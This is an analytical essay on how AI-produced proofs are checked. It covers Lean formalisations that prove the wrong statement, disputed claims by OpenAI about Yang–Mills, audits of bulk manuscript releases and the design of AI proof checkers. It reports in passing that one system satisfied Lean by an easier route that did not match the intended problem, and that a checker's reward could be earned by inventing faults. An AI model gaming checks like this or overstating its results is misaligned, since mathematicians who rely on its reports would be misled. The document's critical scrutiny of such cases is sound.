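The proof imagines a textbook that picks a polynomial equation containing a number n and some unknowns. The book defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivial, provided that N exists. For the equation 2x = n it does, since n = 1 has no solution and N = 1. For x + y = n it doesn't, because x = n and y = 0 always work. But Lean accepts this:

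```
noncomputable def N : ℕ := sInf {n | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (N + 1)

example : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

The function `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, and 0 if the set is empty, much as Lean gives 0 for 2 − 3. The code therefore proves a fact about r = 1, even though the book's r doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues count this as a mistranslation and say that a faithful translator would have to refuse to translate the text.

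To refuse correctly, it would have to determine whether N exists. Deciding whether even a single n qualifies requires determining whether a search for solutions will ever succeed, which is a halting problem. Someone with a hypothetical device that answers such questions could test n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until they found N, but the search would never end if N didn't exist. The theorem shows that no method avoids this for all equations with nine or more unknowns besides n. More complicated definitions produce questions at every higher finite level of difficulty, which is what the researchers mean by "harder than any computational problem".

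The result depends on the strong assumption that the translator handles every text of this kind, always gives an answer and never makes a mistake. It doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes replies "I can't tell", which the researchers say a trustworthy one would have to do. The translator could also add "suppose that N exists" as a visible assumption and leave a person to judge whether the book had justified it. A person following a fixed method would face the same limit as an AI.

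The theorem also has little bearing on ordinary papers, whose authors are expected to prove that the objects they define exist. Both Navier–Stokes mismatches arose because the system used an easier way to pass Lean's checks, not because a question was undecidable.

A project at Meta provides better evidence about practice. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who wrote on the Lean community's forum that Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of one book's target statements, but that he couldn't find a single accurate one. This was one reader's judgment of one book, though another reader found that the algebraic geometry folder had succeeded only with material already in Mathlib.

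### What OpenAI announced about Yang–Mills

The Navier–Stokes announcement at least matched one of Clay's four statements. On 26 October OpenAI made a claim about another Millennium problem, and that announcement went furthest beyond what the code established.

Yang–Mills theory underlies physicists' description of the forces between elementary particles. The Yang–Mills problem is to prove that a quantum version of the theory exists in four dimensions and has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a blog post by Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, quotes OpenAI's announcement, in which the company claimed a rigorous existence proof for several theories, including quantum chromodynamics (the theory of quarks) and "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". OpenAI said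 it had finished a Lean formalisation of Yang–Mills existence ten days earlier.

OpenAI published neither the code nor the 1,147-page manuscript that day. It gave them to five physicists led by David Gross, including Arthur Jaffe, who had co-written the problem's official description with Edward Witten. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results called for immediate publication. The physicists later defended the delay, saying they had a responsibility to check the claim before distributing it.

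On 10 November they declared themselves satisfied and released the code, about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked whether the Lean formalisation corresponded to the problem. They vouched for the formal statement but did not vouch for the written proof, which they said "we do not claim to fully understand".

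That statement may not amount to half of the Millennium problem, although Mint says that the proof cleared the first of the problem's two hurdles. Jaffe and Witten's description of the problem specifically excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless one also establishes properties of the limit, such as a mass gap and the axioms of quantum field theory.

A compactness argument can show that a limit exists without identifying it or showing that there is only one. For example, the numbers 1, −1, 1, −1, … all lie between −1 and 1, so a general theorem guarantees that some selection of them approaches a limit. Taking every other term gives the limit 1 if one starts with the first term, or −1 if one starts with the second. For Yang–Mills, one constructs the theory in a finite box and takes the limit as the box grows. According to HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*,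 the accompanying paper itself notes that it proves neither a unique limit nor a mass gap.

In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit calls the claim to have solved half of the problem "simply untrue". He has the better case based on the wording of the description, which lists the mass gap among the properties that would make a result stronger than weak existence. The theorem may still be valuable. Witten called it a "very important milestone", though he expected the mass gap itself to be "pretty far off".

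Woit's objection to the rest of the announcement is more serious. The physicists released the manuscript in late November, and he found that its "completion of the Standard Model" was a theory with no Higgs field. That field gives many particles their mass in the Standard Model, so it is hard to see how a theory without it could be a completion in the usual sense. He also found nothing in the material on quantum chromodynamics about how quarks form protons and neutrons. Woit called OpenAI's wording fraudulent. The manuscript can't settle whether OpenAI intended to deceive, but anyone who knows the subject can now check whether it has the gaps he describes. The physicists have also published assessments of these two parts, but Woit calls the assessments "highly incomplete", so the broadest claims in the announcement have been checked the least.

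## Auditing AI results released in bulk

Five physicists spent two weeks checking the formal statement in OpenAI's Yang–Mills announcement before they were satisfied with it. By then the company had published hundreds of other results, without a committee ready to review each one. When a laboratory releases many results at once, reviewers have to choose which to read, and everyone else has to find out how much a favourable review covered.

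### Ten results in 249 pages

The first large batch came out on 1 August 2026. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes 249 pages on ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra found all ten arguments using about $2,000 worth of tokens, at the company's prices for its Sol model. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same internal version of Astra, which also formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that none had been peer reviewed. The Lean repository labelled its main results "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI agents had reviewed them.

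Sienicki and Sienicki collected 18 assessments of individual chapters, between one and three for each, and sorted what the reviewers found into four outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed error | A false statement, invalid step, violated condition or counterexample | None still standing in a main result |
| Unresolved gap | A necessary step lacks the justification that others need to check it | Possibly in Chapter 8 |
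| Expository omission | A reader can supply the missing derivation without changing the claim | An optimisation in Chapter 10 that the manuscript calls "direct" |
| Verification incomplete | The reviewer didn't check deeply enough for a verdict either way | Chapter 8 |

"Verification incomplete" describes the review rather than the proof, and something similar applies to chapters that received good reports. Chapter 1 bounds the share of n-dimensional space that equal balls can fill. For large n the bound is roughly 2^(−αn), and one reviewer independently calculated

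α = ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.6044,

which agrees with the manuscript. But the reviewers didn't derive all the estimates leading up to that constant afresh, so a mistake in one of them could have escaped notice.

Chapter 8 is about convex bodies whose centre of gravity is the only point inside them with whole-number coordinates. For example, the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) is such a body, with area 4½. Eugène Ehrhart conjectured that the volume of such a body in n dimensions is at most (n + 1)ⁿ/n!, which is also 4½ when n = 2. One reviewer of OpenAI's proof wanted minor revisions. Another wanted major revisions because several analytic steps were too compressed to check independently, but offered no counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki sensibly refused to average the two recommendations.

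The Lean proof of the main result contains no `sorry`, so the doubt is mainly about the written argument, as it was for Navier–Stokes.

### Who the auditors were

The project was less independent than the title *A Human Audit* suggests. Its organisers, Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki, wrote some of the reports and acknowledge that they are not independent of the record they assess. Mikołaj Sienicki works at an academy of information technology in Warsaw. Krzysztof Sienicki holds a chair of theoretical physics at a body called Naturally Intelligent Systems, which published the assessment form for reviewers. The two had also raised the mistaken objection to Chapter 6 that they later withdrew.

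Sienicki and Sienicki thank other contributors, most of them mathematicians, but some preferred to remain unnamed, and the 18 documents may not come from 18 different reviewers. The project also accepted analyses led by an AI system if a person had checked and adopted them. For some reports, the archive doesn't show how much of the work AI did. They recommend that future reports record each reviewer's expertise. This would help because a report of no errors is much stronger evidence from a specialist in convex geometry than from a general reader. First Proof's editors, by contrast, recruited specialists for every problem. The audit is most useful where it lists unfinished checks.

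Several reviewers had reservations about credit rather than correctness. In all three reports on Chapter 5, which gives lower bounds for the difficulty of a calculation called the permanent, reviewers judged the mathematics favourably but objected that its general tools were already well known and that the manuscript should separate these from the new constructions. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* made the complaint much more harshly. Lean proofs don't address it, because Lean's kernel doesn't check citations.

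### What later papers confirm

Other mathematicians began using the August results within weeks, and their papers provide further evidence. Chapter 3 is about groups, which are collections of reversible operations that one can combine. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can imitate it as closely as one likes. The integers under addition are sofic, because moving every point in a large circle of points one place along imitates adding 1. OpenAI's model constructed the first known groups that are not sofic.

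Francesco Fournier-Facio then found a different source of non-sofic groups using the same technical criterion. Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom studied how the construction works and derived more examples from it. People who work this closely with an argument have a good chance of noticing if it fails. But they don't have to check the parts of Chapter 3 that they don't use, and an error in a shared criterion would also affect the new examples.

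A separate derivation avoids that weakness. Connes's rigidity conjecture is that certain groups are completely determined by their von Neumann algebras, which are infinite-dimensional objects built from the groups. Two different groups of this kind with the same algebra would refute it. The mathematician Zhou found such a pair with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, independently of OpenAI and at about the same time. If Zhou's proof is right, the conjecture is false even if Chapter 4 contains a mistake. But OpenAI claimed an infinite family of such groups, which one pair doesn't establish.

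Sienicki and Sienicki find the strongest support for Chapter 7, on the closest vector problem. The problem is to find the point of a regular n-dimensional grid nearest to a given target. OpenAI's theorem is that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find a grid point whose distance from the target is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the smallest. In a later preprint, Song raised the factor to n^(1/8−ε) for any small positive ε. In a million dimensions, the two factors are about 1.035 and a little under 5.6. An algorithm that always achieved the smaller factor would also achieve the larger one, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's if both use the same assumptions. Song could have proved the stronger theorem without reading Chapter 7.

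A preprint by Liu related to Chapter 8 studies the bodies that reach Ehrhart's maximum. Identifying the shapes with an area of exactly 4½ doesn't prove that no other shape has a larger area, so the preprint doesn't resolve the reviewer's doubts. The reference work MathWorld now mentions many of the August results, but its entries are even weaker evidence, because an editor can add a theorem without checking its proof.

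### Counting the October release

Sienicki and Sienicki had at least one report on every chapter, but nobody could arrange that for the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released on 6 October. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. Quanta Magazine later put the number of results at 377. It is unclear why the counts differ, but some families may have two main results, or the repository may have changed. By either count, there are about half as many distinct results as manuscripts.

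By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). This seems to be a share of the manuscripts rather than of the 372 families, because 42 per cent of the manuscripts is about 300, close to the 290 results with Lean code that Kevin Buzzard discussed, while 42 per cent of the families is only 156. The code for around 38 of those 290 didn't state the paper's main theorem, so Lean had probably checked the central claim of only about 250 manuscripts, or 35 per cent.

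OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one of them contained a sign error and the other two relied on it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. Both accounts could be true if a message from outside prompted the audit.

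A single sign error invalidated three papers, so reviewers can't treat the manuscripts in a bulk release as independent evidence. The error also gives them a reason to start with the papers that others depend on.

The 17 changed manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the release, but that counts only problems found within a day. thezvi argued soon afterwards that OpenAI's own checking must have been fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and had found few. This argument is somewhat convincing for the famous problems, but much less so for a specialised result that perhaps a dozen people could assess, especially if none of them has opened the file.

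Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the release's list of abstracts, which ran to about 40 pages. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, thought seven were relevant, and found one verified in Lean. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the manuscripts he saw cited other people's work better than before. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a senior colleague couldn't understand the solution to one of his favourite problems and, as a journal editor, would have put it "straight into the bin". There doesn't seem to be a public count of how many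 manuscripts outsiders have read in full.

Later work has supported at least one theorem from the October release. The release included a claim that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8 (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis implies this claim because it rules out zeros with real part greater than ½. As with Song's theorem, the later proof supports the result but doesn't check OpenAI's argument for it.

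### Kakeya and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October, alongside its Yang–Mills claim, OpenAI released papers on two other long-standing problems. One was the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but the conjecture says it must have the same dimension as the space around it. Mathematicians had already proved this in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claimed a proof for any number of dimensions, Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI's release three weeks earlier had included a proof for four dimensions. The general result implies the four-dimensional one, but it supports it less strongly than Song supported Chapter 7, because both Kakeya proofs came from the same company.

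The other paper claims to disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Suppose there are n switches and a list of conditions, each involving three switches, and the task is to decide whether some setting satisfies them all. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis is that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the hardest cases. A disproof must show that, however small c is, some algorithm does better.

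Many theorems about how hard other tasks are assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a stronger version of it. One is in a paper by Saha, Xu and Ye, which OpenAI listed in August among five that followed its disproof of the unit-distance conjecture. The paper shows that finding the furthest pair among a set of points takes quadratic time if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The strong hypothesis implies the ordinary one, so if OpenAI's October paper is right, both are false. Saha, Xu and Ye's proof may still be correct, but it would no longer give any reason to think the task takes quadratic time.

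OpenAI published the model's output for both problems, so experts could begin to examine it. It is unclear whether anyone outside the company has checked either proof in full.

### The advisory group and the complaints about secrecy

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a statement about the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. Ten days later OpenAI announced an independent advisory group of mathematicians, now based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI helped to assemble the group, as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* notes, but its members include Martin Hairer, who had signed the Fields medallists' statement. The group advises OpenAI and other AI companies on how to present and release results. NPR reports that it has no say in how fast OpenAI pursues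 new results.

On 29 September the group published recommendations. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that it urged companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them, and not to use them for marketing. OpenAI followed this advice in part, releasing the October manuscripts with an average computing cost and the number of problems attempted, but without the model's name or the computing time for each problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that it didn't disclose the prompts either, though thezvi quotes a line from one. The line instructed the model to "present a full solution" even to an open problem, which does little to encourage it to report failure.

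International Business Times reported that the advisory group had not endorsed the results, which is much more plausible than Engadget's report that the group had confirmed them. The group's job was to advise on publication, and it could hardly have refereed 722 manuscripts in the two weeks since it was created.

Some mathematicians objected that OpenAI had published too much at once. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought it should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release "not a demonstration of science, but a demonstration of power" and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company. OpenAI replied that the manuscripts were raw research data and that some results without Lean proofs could be wrong. It promised to withdraw any that it couldn't repair, to improve citations and exposition in future, and to pay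 for workshops on the results.

Townsend's proposal would have saved readers from the sign error. But it would also have kept more than half of the manuscripts private for longer, and other people might have spent months on problems the model had already solved. Publishing all the manuscripts and clearly labeling how far each had been verified would have addressed both concerns, at least for readers who checked the labels.

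Other complaints were about what OpenAI withheld. Andrew Sutherland of MIT said the claim that a single agent solved problems from a single prompt should be considered unverified until people can use the model and repeat the results. He also wanted a list of the thousands of problems the model had failed to solve, so that mathematicians could see whether it succeeds mainly on neglected problems, as happened with many of Erdős's. OpenAI says it is working to release the model but has given no date. Some of the problems were so specific that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond to Scientific American's question about this.

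The same lack of access makes disputes over credit hard to settle. Tristan Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more than it admitted about his and Alpöge's approach to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs, and without the company's records outsiders can't check either account.

At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, mathematicians complained that this secrecy leads to needless errors and could create an illusion of progress. The unpublished Yang–Mills manuscript was a recent example. The advisory group could request its release but not require it.

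## AI checkers that decide what experts read

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning by the mathematician Henry Cohn that people who produce AI solutions without verifying them can shift substantial work onto everyone else. One response is to use an AI checker, a language model that looks for errors in a written proof and either rejects it or passes it to an expert. The expert can still reject a wrong proof that the checker passed, but a correct proof that the checker rejected may never have another reader.

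### How much reading a checker saves

Suppose that 10 of 100 proofs are right, and that a checker removes 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. On average it passes 0.1 × 90 = 9 wrong proofs and 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 right ones. Experts then read about 18 proofs, half of them right, instead of 100. In general, the number they read for each right proof is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f)),

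where p is the share of proofs that are right, r is the share of wrong proofs that the checker rejects, and f is the share of right proofs that it rejects. Here the result is about 1.95, compared with 10 without a checker.

The checker helps much less when fewer proofs are correct. If only one proof in 100 is correct, experts using the same checker still read more than ten wrong proofs for each correct one. A weaker checker also helps less. If 10 proofs in 100 are correct and the checker removes 62 per cent of the wrong ones, experts read about 43 proofs, and fewer than a quarter of those are correct.

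### Proposing an error, then testing it

An obvious way to build a checker is to ask a model several times whether a proof is correct and count the votes. Nie and colleagues found that 64 votes did no better than 16 on Putnam competition problems. Rejecting a proof whenever any of 16 judgements found fault was worse, because it usually rejected more than 10 per cent of the correct proofs.

The checker OSVerify separates finding possible errors from deciding whether they matter. Its proposer reads the whole proof and lists possible errors. It then splits the proof into halves and then quarters, and searches each piece with the full proof still available. The validator takes one proposed error at a time and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial.

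For example, a one-line proof that the sum of two even numbers is even writes them as 2a and 2b. An objection that it assumes a = b is not real. An objection that it doesn't explain why a + b is a whole number is real but minor. If the proof had written both numbers as 2a, it would have covered only equal numbers, which would be a substantial error.

The validator judges each proposed error 16 times. A proof's score is the largest share of "substantial" votes for any one error, and OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a chosen threshold. The table shows the share of wrong proofs that each method rejected when it could reject at most 5 per cent of the right ones. All three methods used gpt-oss-120b. The researchers chose this fairly weak model to imitate the situation where a checker faces problems beyond its own ability.

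| Test set | Wrong / right proofs | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam problems | 58 / 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (contest problems) | 163 / 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof questions | 59 / 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The 90 per cent in the opening example is therefore realistic for Putnam problems, while the 62 per cent is closer to what this checker achieves on research questions.

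These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the researchers chose each threshold after seeing which correct proofs it would reject. In a fairer test on the Putnam problems, they fixed the threshold beforehand using other correct solutions. OSVerify, without the trained validator, rejected 45 of the 58 wrong proofs and 2 of the 50 correct ones, which is still a good result. But all 50 correct proofs were official solutions and all the wrong ones were written by AI models, so differences in style may have helped the checker tell them apart. The First Proof set is a better guide to research, but it has only 35 correct proofs, so a 5 per cent limit allows the checker to reject just one of them.

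### Rewriting a proof before checking it

A late step in a long proof may use a slightly stronger version of an earlier result than was proved. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, published in May 2026, describes a checker designed to expose such mismatches. A language model first rewrites the proof as a set of modules in ordinary language, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. Modules can cite one another, but not in a circle. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the conclusions the module cites are correct. A further step sorts the reported problems according to how strict the user wants to be. The system can repeat the procedure several times and accept the proof only if it passes every run.

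One of the checker's successes was finding an error in a solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, which concerns "aquaesulian" functions. The solution showed that a set S never contains both a number d and its opposite −d. A later lemma used this as if it implied that all the nonzero members of S had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition and not the second. The rewritten proof put the two claims next to each other, and the checker detected the difference.

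As with Lean translations, a model that rewrites a proof may repair a faulty step while restating it. The system can compare the two versions and correct discrepancies, but it uses a language model for that comparison too. Requiring every run to accept a proof can also mean rejecting more correct ones. If each run wrongly rejected 5 per cent of correct proofs, independently of the others, at least one of eight runs would reject about 34 per cent of them (1 − 0.95⁸). The real figure would be lower because runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, but adding runs can never reduce it.

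The developers tested the method on 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. The method found more of these errors than a model that read each paper as a whole, and raised fewer objections that matched no known error. Both methods still missed roughly 40 per cent of the errors after eight runs. Checkers had done far worse a year earlier. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models in May 2025 on 83 published papers with 91 serious errors. The best model found 21.1 per cent of the errors, and only 6.1 per cent of its objections matched a known error. The two tests used different papers, so they can't show exactly how much checkers have improved.

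### Twenty-four errors from the First Proof reports

An author's correction usually shows where an error was, but not always what was wrong. The referee reports from First Proof's second batch give both, so the developers of pseudo-formalisation turned them into a benchmark. They left out one of the four AI systems because its proofs contained too many errors, and kept only solutions on which all the referees agreed. This left 16 proofs, of which 3 were correct and 13 contained a total of 24 known errors.

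In a single run, the new method found 66 per cent of the errors, or about 16 of the 24. A model that read the original proofs found 54 per cent, or about 13. The share of objections that matched a known error was almost the same for both, at 77 and 76 per cent respectively. Some of the remaining objections may also have been correct, because a referee who finds a fatal flaw has little reason to list every other mistake.

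A lead of three errors is small, and the benchmark leaves out the proofs that divided the referees, which are probably the hardest to judge. The same model, GPT-5.5, compiled the list of errors from the reports, did the checking, and decided which objections matched the list. Mohammed Abouzaid, who started First Proof, is one of the method's developers, so the team had expert knowledge of the reports, but the evaluation wasn't independent. The benchmark has only three correct proofs, too few to show how often the method would reject a correct one.

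### Checkers trained on experts' marks

To train a checker, developers need proofs that someone has already judged. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek had experts score AI-written proofs of contest problems. A complete and rigorous proof earned 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions ½, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The checker wrote a report on each proof and gave its own score, s′. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it with

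1 − |s′ − s|,

where s was the expert's score. A checker could earn the full reward by giving the right score and inventing faults to justify it. The experts therefore scored some of the reports as well, and a second model learned from these scores to judge whether the reported faults were real. In later rounds the models labelled new proofs themselves.

Suppose an expert overlooks a fatal flaw in a proof and gives it a mark of 1. A checker that finds the flaw and gives 0 earns no reward, while one that also overlooks it earns the full reward. Scattered mistakes like this may do little harm, because most marks still reward correct judgments. But if experts regularly miss one type of error, the checker learns to miss it too. A test set marked by similar experts wouldn't reveal the problem, because those experts would miss the same errors.

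Nie and colleagues trained OSVerify's validator on 1,687 proposed errors in proofs. If a proof counted as correct, they labelled every proposed error in it a false alarm. If it counted as wrong, they used a proposed error only when a model with access to the official answer confirmed it in at least three of five votes. This check can filter out some of the bad training data that results when a marker wrongly fails a proof, but nothing stops a real error from being labelled a false alarm when a marker wrongly passes one. The risk is limited because 774 of the 903 false alarms came from the Putnam collection and only 129 from sets of marked AI proofs.

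Experts sometimes pass incorrect proofs in such sets. Experts with doctoral-level training labelled every step of the 200 AI-written solutions in Hard2Verify and found no mistake in 42 of them. Nie and colleagues re-examined the set and concluded that five of those 42, or 12 per cent, were wrong.

One of the five was about a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The experts had marked every step of the solution correct, but it falsely claimed that every cut must run all the way across. If you cut a square in half horizontally and then cut only the lower half in two vertically, the vertical cut stops in the middle of the square, where only the two lower rectangles have a corner.

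All five label changes were from right to wrong. If OSVerify had rejected any of these solutions, the new label would make that rejection count as correct instead of false, so it matters that an independent expert confirmed the changes.

### When the discarded proofs are the unusual ones

A checker's average false-rejection rate doesn't show which correct proofs it rejects. Suppose the opening example is scaled up to 1,000 proofs, 100 of them correct, and five of the correct ones use an unconventional method. If the checker rejects exactly those five, its false-rejection rate is still only 5 per cent. Experts read 185 proofs, 95 of them correct, but not the five from which they might have learned the most.

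They would also have trouble discovering the loss, because an expert who read a random 50 of the 815 proofs the checker discarded would have only about a 27 per cent chance of finding even one of the five.

AI checkers may reject valid proofs more often when the proofs are unusual. Naik and colleagues found that models rejected more correct olympiad proofs when a prompt demanded strict step-by-step evaluation. They suggest that a model reading this way may miss how the overall structure resolves an apparent local problem. With prompts they had tuned to catch errors, the models rejected up to 37 per cent of correct proofs. Sun's checker rejects a proof after five rounds without progress, even if it has found no flaw, so the model's ignorance of a field can lead it to reject a valid proof. It did not approve three of eleven valid First Proof solutions because the model was unfamiliar with the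 field's conventions, and an unfamiliar method could cause the same problem.

This evidence is indirect because neither Nie and colleagues nor *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* reports false rejections separately for proofs that take an unusual approach. On the First Proof set, OSVerify is allowed to reject one correct proof, and that rejection counts the same whether the proof is routine or the most original of the 35.

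Researchers could test this by running checkers repeatedly on correct proofs that surprised experts, such as the unit-distance disproof and ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about the random heat equation. They could then compare the rejection rate with the rate for routine proofs of similar length. They would need a model that hadn't learned about the surprising results in training.

An and colleagues report that their system QED produced 214 candidate proofs, that its checker accepted 17, and that experts then accepted all 17. That is a good record, but the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as about 16 per cent. Because this result covers only accepted proofs, it doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected candidates were correct.

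### Mistakes in research papers

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, with stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints about central problems in several areas of mathematics. It found at least one nontrivial mistake in each, which human experts confirmed. The main conclusions still held after revisions.

This is an excellent result for authors who want to correct a paper, but it is more worrying for a checker that decides what experts read. OSVerify rejects a proof if it confirms one substantial error, so it would have discarded 11 papers whose main conclusions hold if it had counted these mistakes as substantial. Giving the expert both the paper and the objection would be safer in such cases. The paper doesn't report how many objections the experts dismissed, so it is hard to estimate how much of their time the false alarms took.

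*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a statement about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 50 years. OSVerify, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error and suggested corrections for the three places it affected. If each of the twelve rounds had had an independent one-in-two chance of catching the error, the chance of all of them missing it would have been 1 in 4,096. The rounds probably shared a weakness that made them miss it, so their favourable results were much weaker evidence than those of twelve independent checks would have been.

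The same notes describe a manuscript on a conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer. OSVerify found a major error in the manuscript, GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the repaired proof.

Shurui Liu, who wrote these notes, also co-wrote the OSVerify paper and the Manin proof. Other mathematicians can check the errors for themselves. But people who describe their own tool can choose its most impressive cases, and a few successes don't show how often it misses something that another checker would catch.

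Alessandro Masullo's draft on the Riemann hypothesis runs to 940 pages. Torres reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months before Ravi Vakil posted it. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the proof that they had found with the help of different AI models. The draft's readers were not testing a tool of their own.

Vakil's note doesn't show that any of the problems is fatal. Alpöge's Lean proof doesn't settle this either, because a true theorem can have a faulty proof. Someone who understands Masullo's argument still has to decide whether he can repair it.

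## How much expert work checking and understanding take

Brian Conrad, who had spent months on Masullo's draft, considered it credible and free of major gaps, according to a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* An estimate of the expert time that checking takes should include time like Conrad's even if the proof fails, because nobody knows in advance which proofs will succeed.

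### Expert hours per accepted result

A simple way to measure the expert work behind each accepted result is to divide the hours experts spend on each candidate by the share of candidates that pass. At 12 hours per candidate, each accepted result takes 24 hours if half the candidates pass and 600 hours if 2 per cent pass.

This assumes that wrong proofs take as long to judge as right ones, and some are much quicker. Momus's attempt at Guth's problem failed on its first page. If a right proof takes R hours, a wrong one takes W, and a share p of the candidates is right, the time per accepted result is

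R + W(1 − p)/p.

With R = 12 and W = 3, that gives 15 hours when half the candidates are right and 159 when 2 per cent are. Quick rejection helps a lot, but at the lower rate checkers still spend 147 of the 159 hours on wrong proofs. Low rates are realistic when anyone can submit. Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* quotes Daniel Litt as saying that the good AI solutions from First Proof's open week in February were among "an enormous amount of garbage".

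First Proof's later batches provide figures for the time experts spent judging solutions. In June, 30 referees met for two days, or 60 expert-days, to judge 39 solutions. Each solution therefore took at most about 1.5 expert-days, shared among two or three readers. Since 17 solutions passed, this was about 3.5 expert-days for each accepted solution. In October, 30 reviewers again met for two days and passed 23 solutions, or about 2.6 expert-days for each. These figures exclude the time of the editors, the contributors who had already solved the problems, and the experts who checked the contributors' proofs.

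Producing the solutions cost far less than having experts check them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered all ten June problems for $117, and five of its solutions were accepted. Each accepted solution therefore took about $23 of computing and three days of expert reading time.

Feng and colleagues narrowed 212 flagged answers to Erdős problems down to four that appeared to be new, or one for every 53 candidates. If each candidate took an average of one hour to check, each new answer would have required 53 hours of work, more than a working week. Experts didn't think most of these new answers were worth a paper.

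If each of OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts took as long to referee as a First Proof solution, the full set would take about 1,100 expert-days, or five years for one person. The real figure is probably higher, because First Proof's problems had short proofs. The total is still not large for a profession with tens of thousands of members, but only a few of them can judge any one manuscript, and they have other work.

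### What formal checking saves

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the Lean FRO declared "full confidence" in the 17-million-line Riemann proof the day after its release. First Proof's panel members needed twice as long to check solutions of a few pages.

In the formula above, formal checking makes both R and W small. Lean rejects failed attempts before any expert sees them, so a higher failure rate raises the computing bill but adds little work for experts. Experts still have to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, other people had done that work long before Alpöge finished, so the one day doesn't include it.

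Models can now write formal proofs, which saves work that until recently people had to do themselves. Hales's group spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture.

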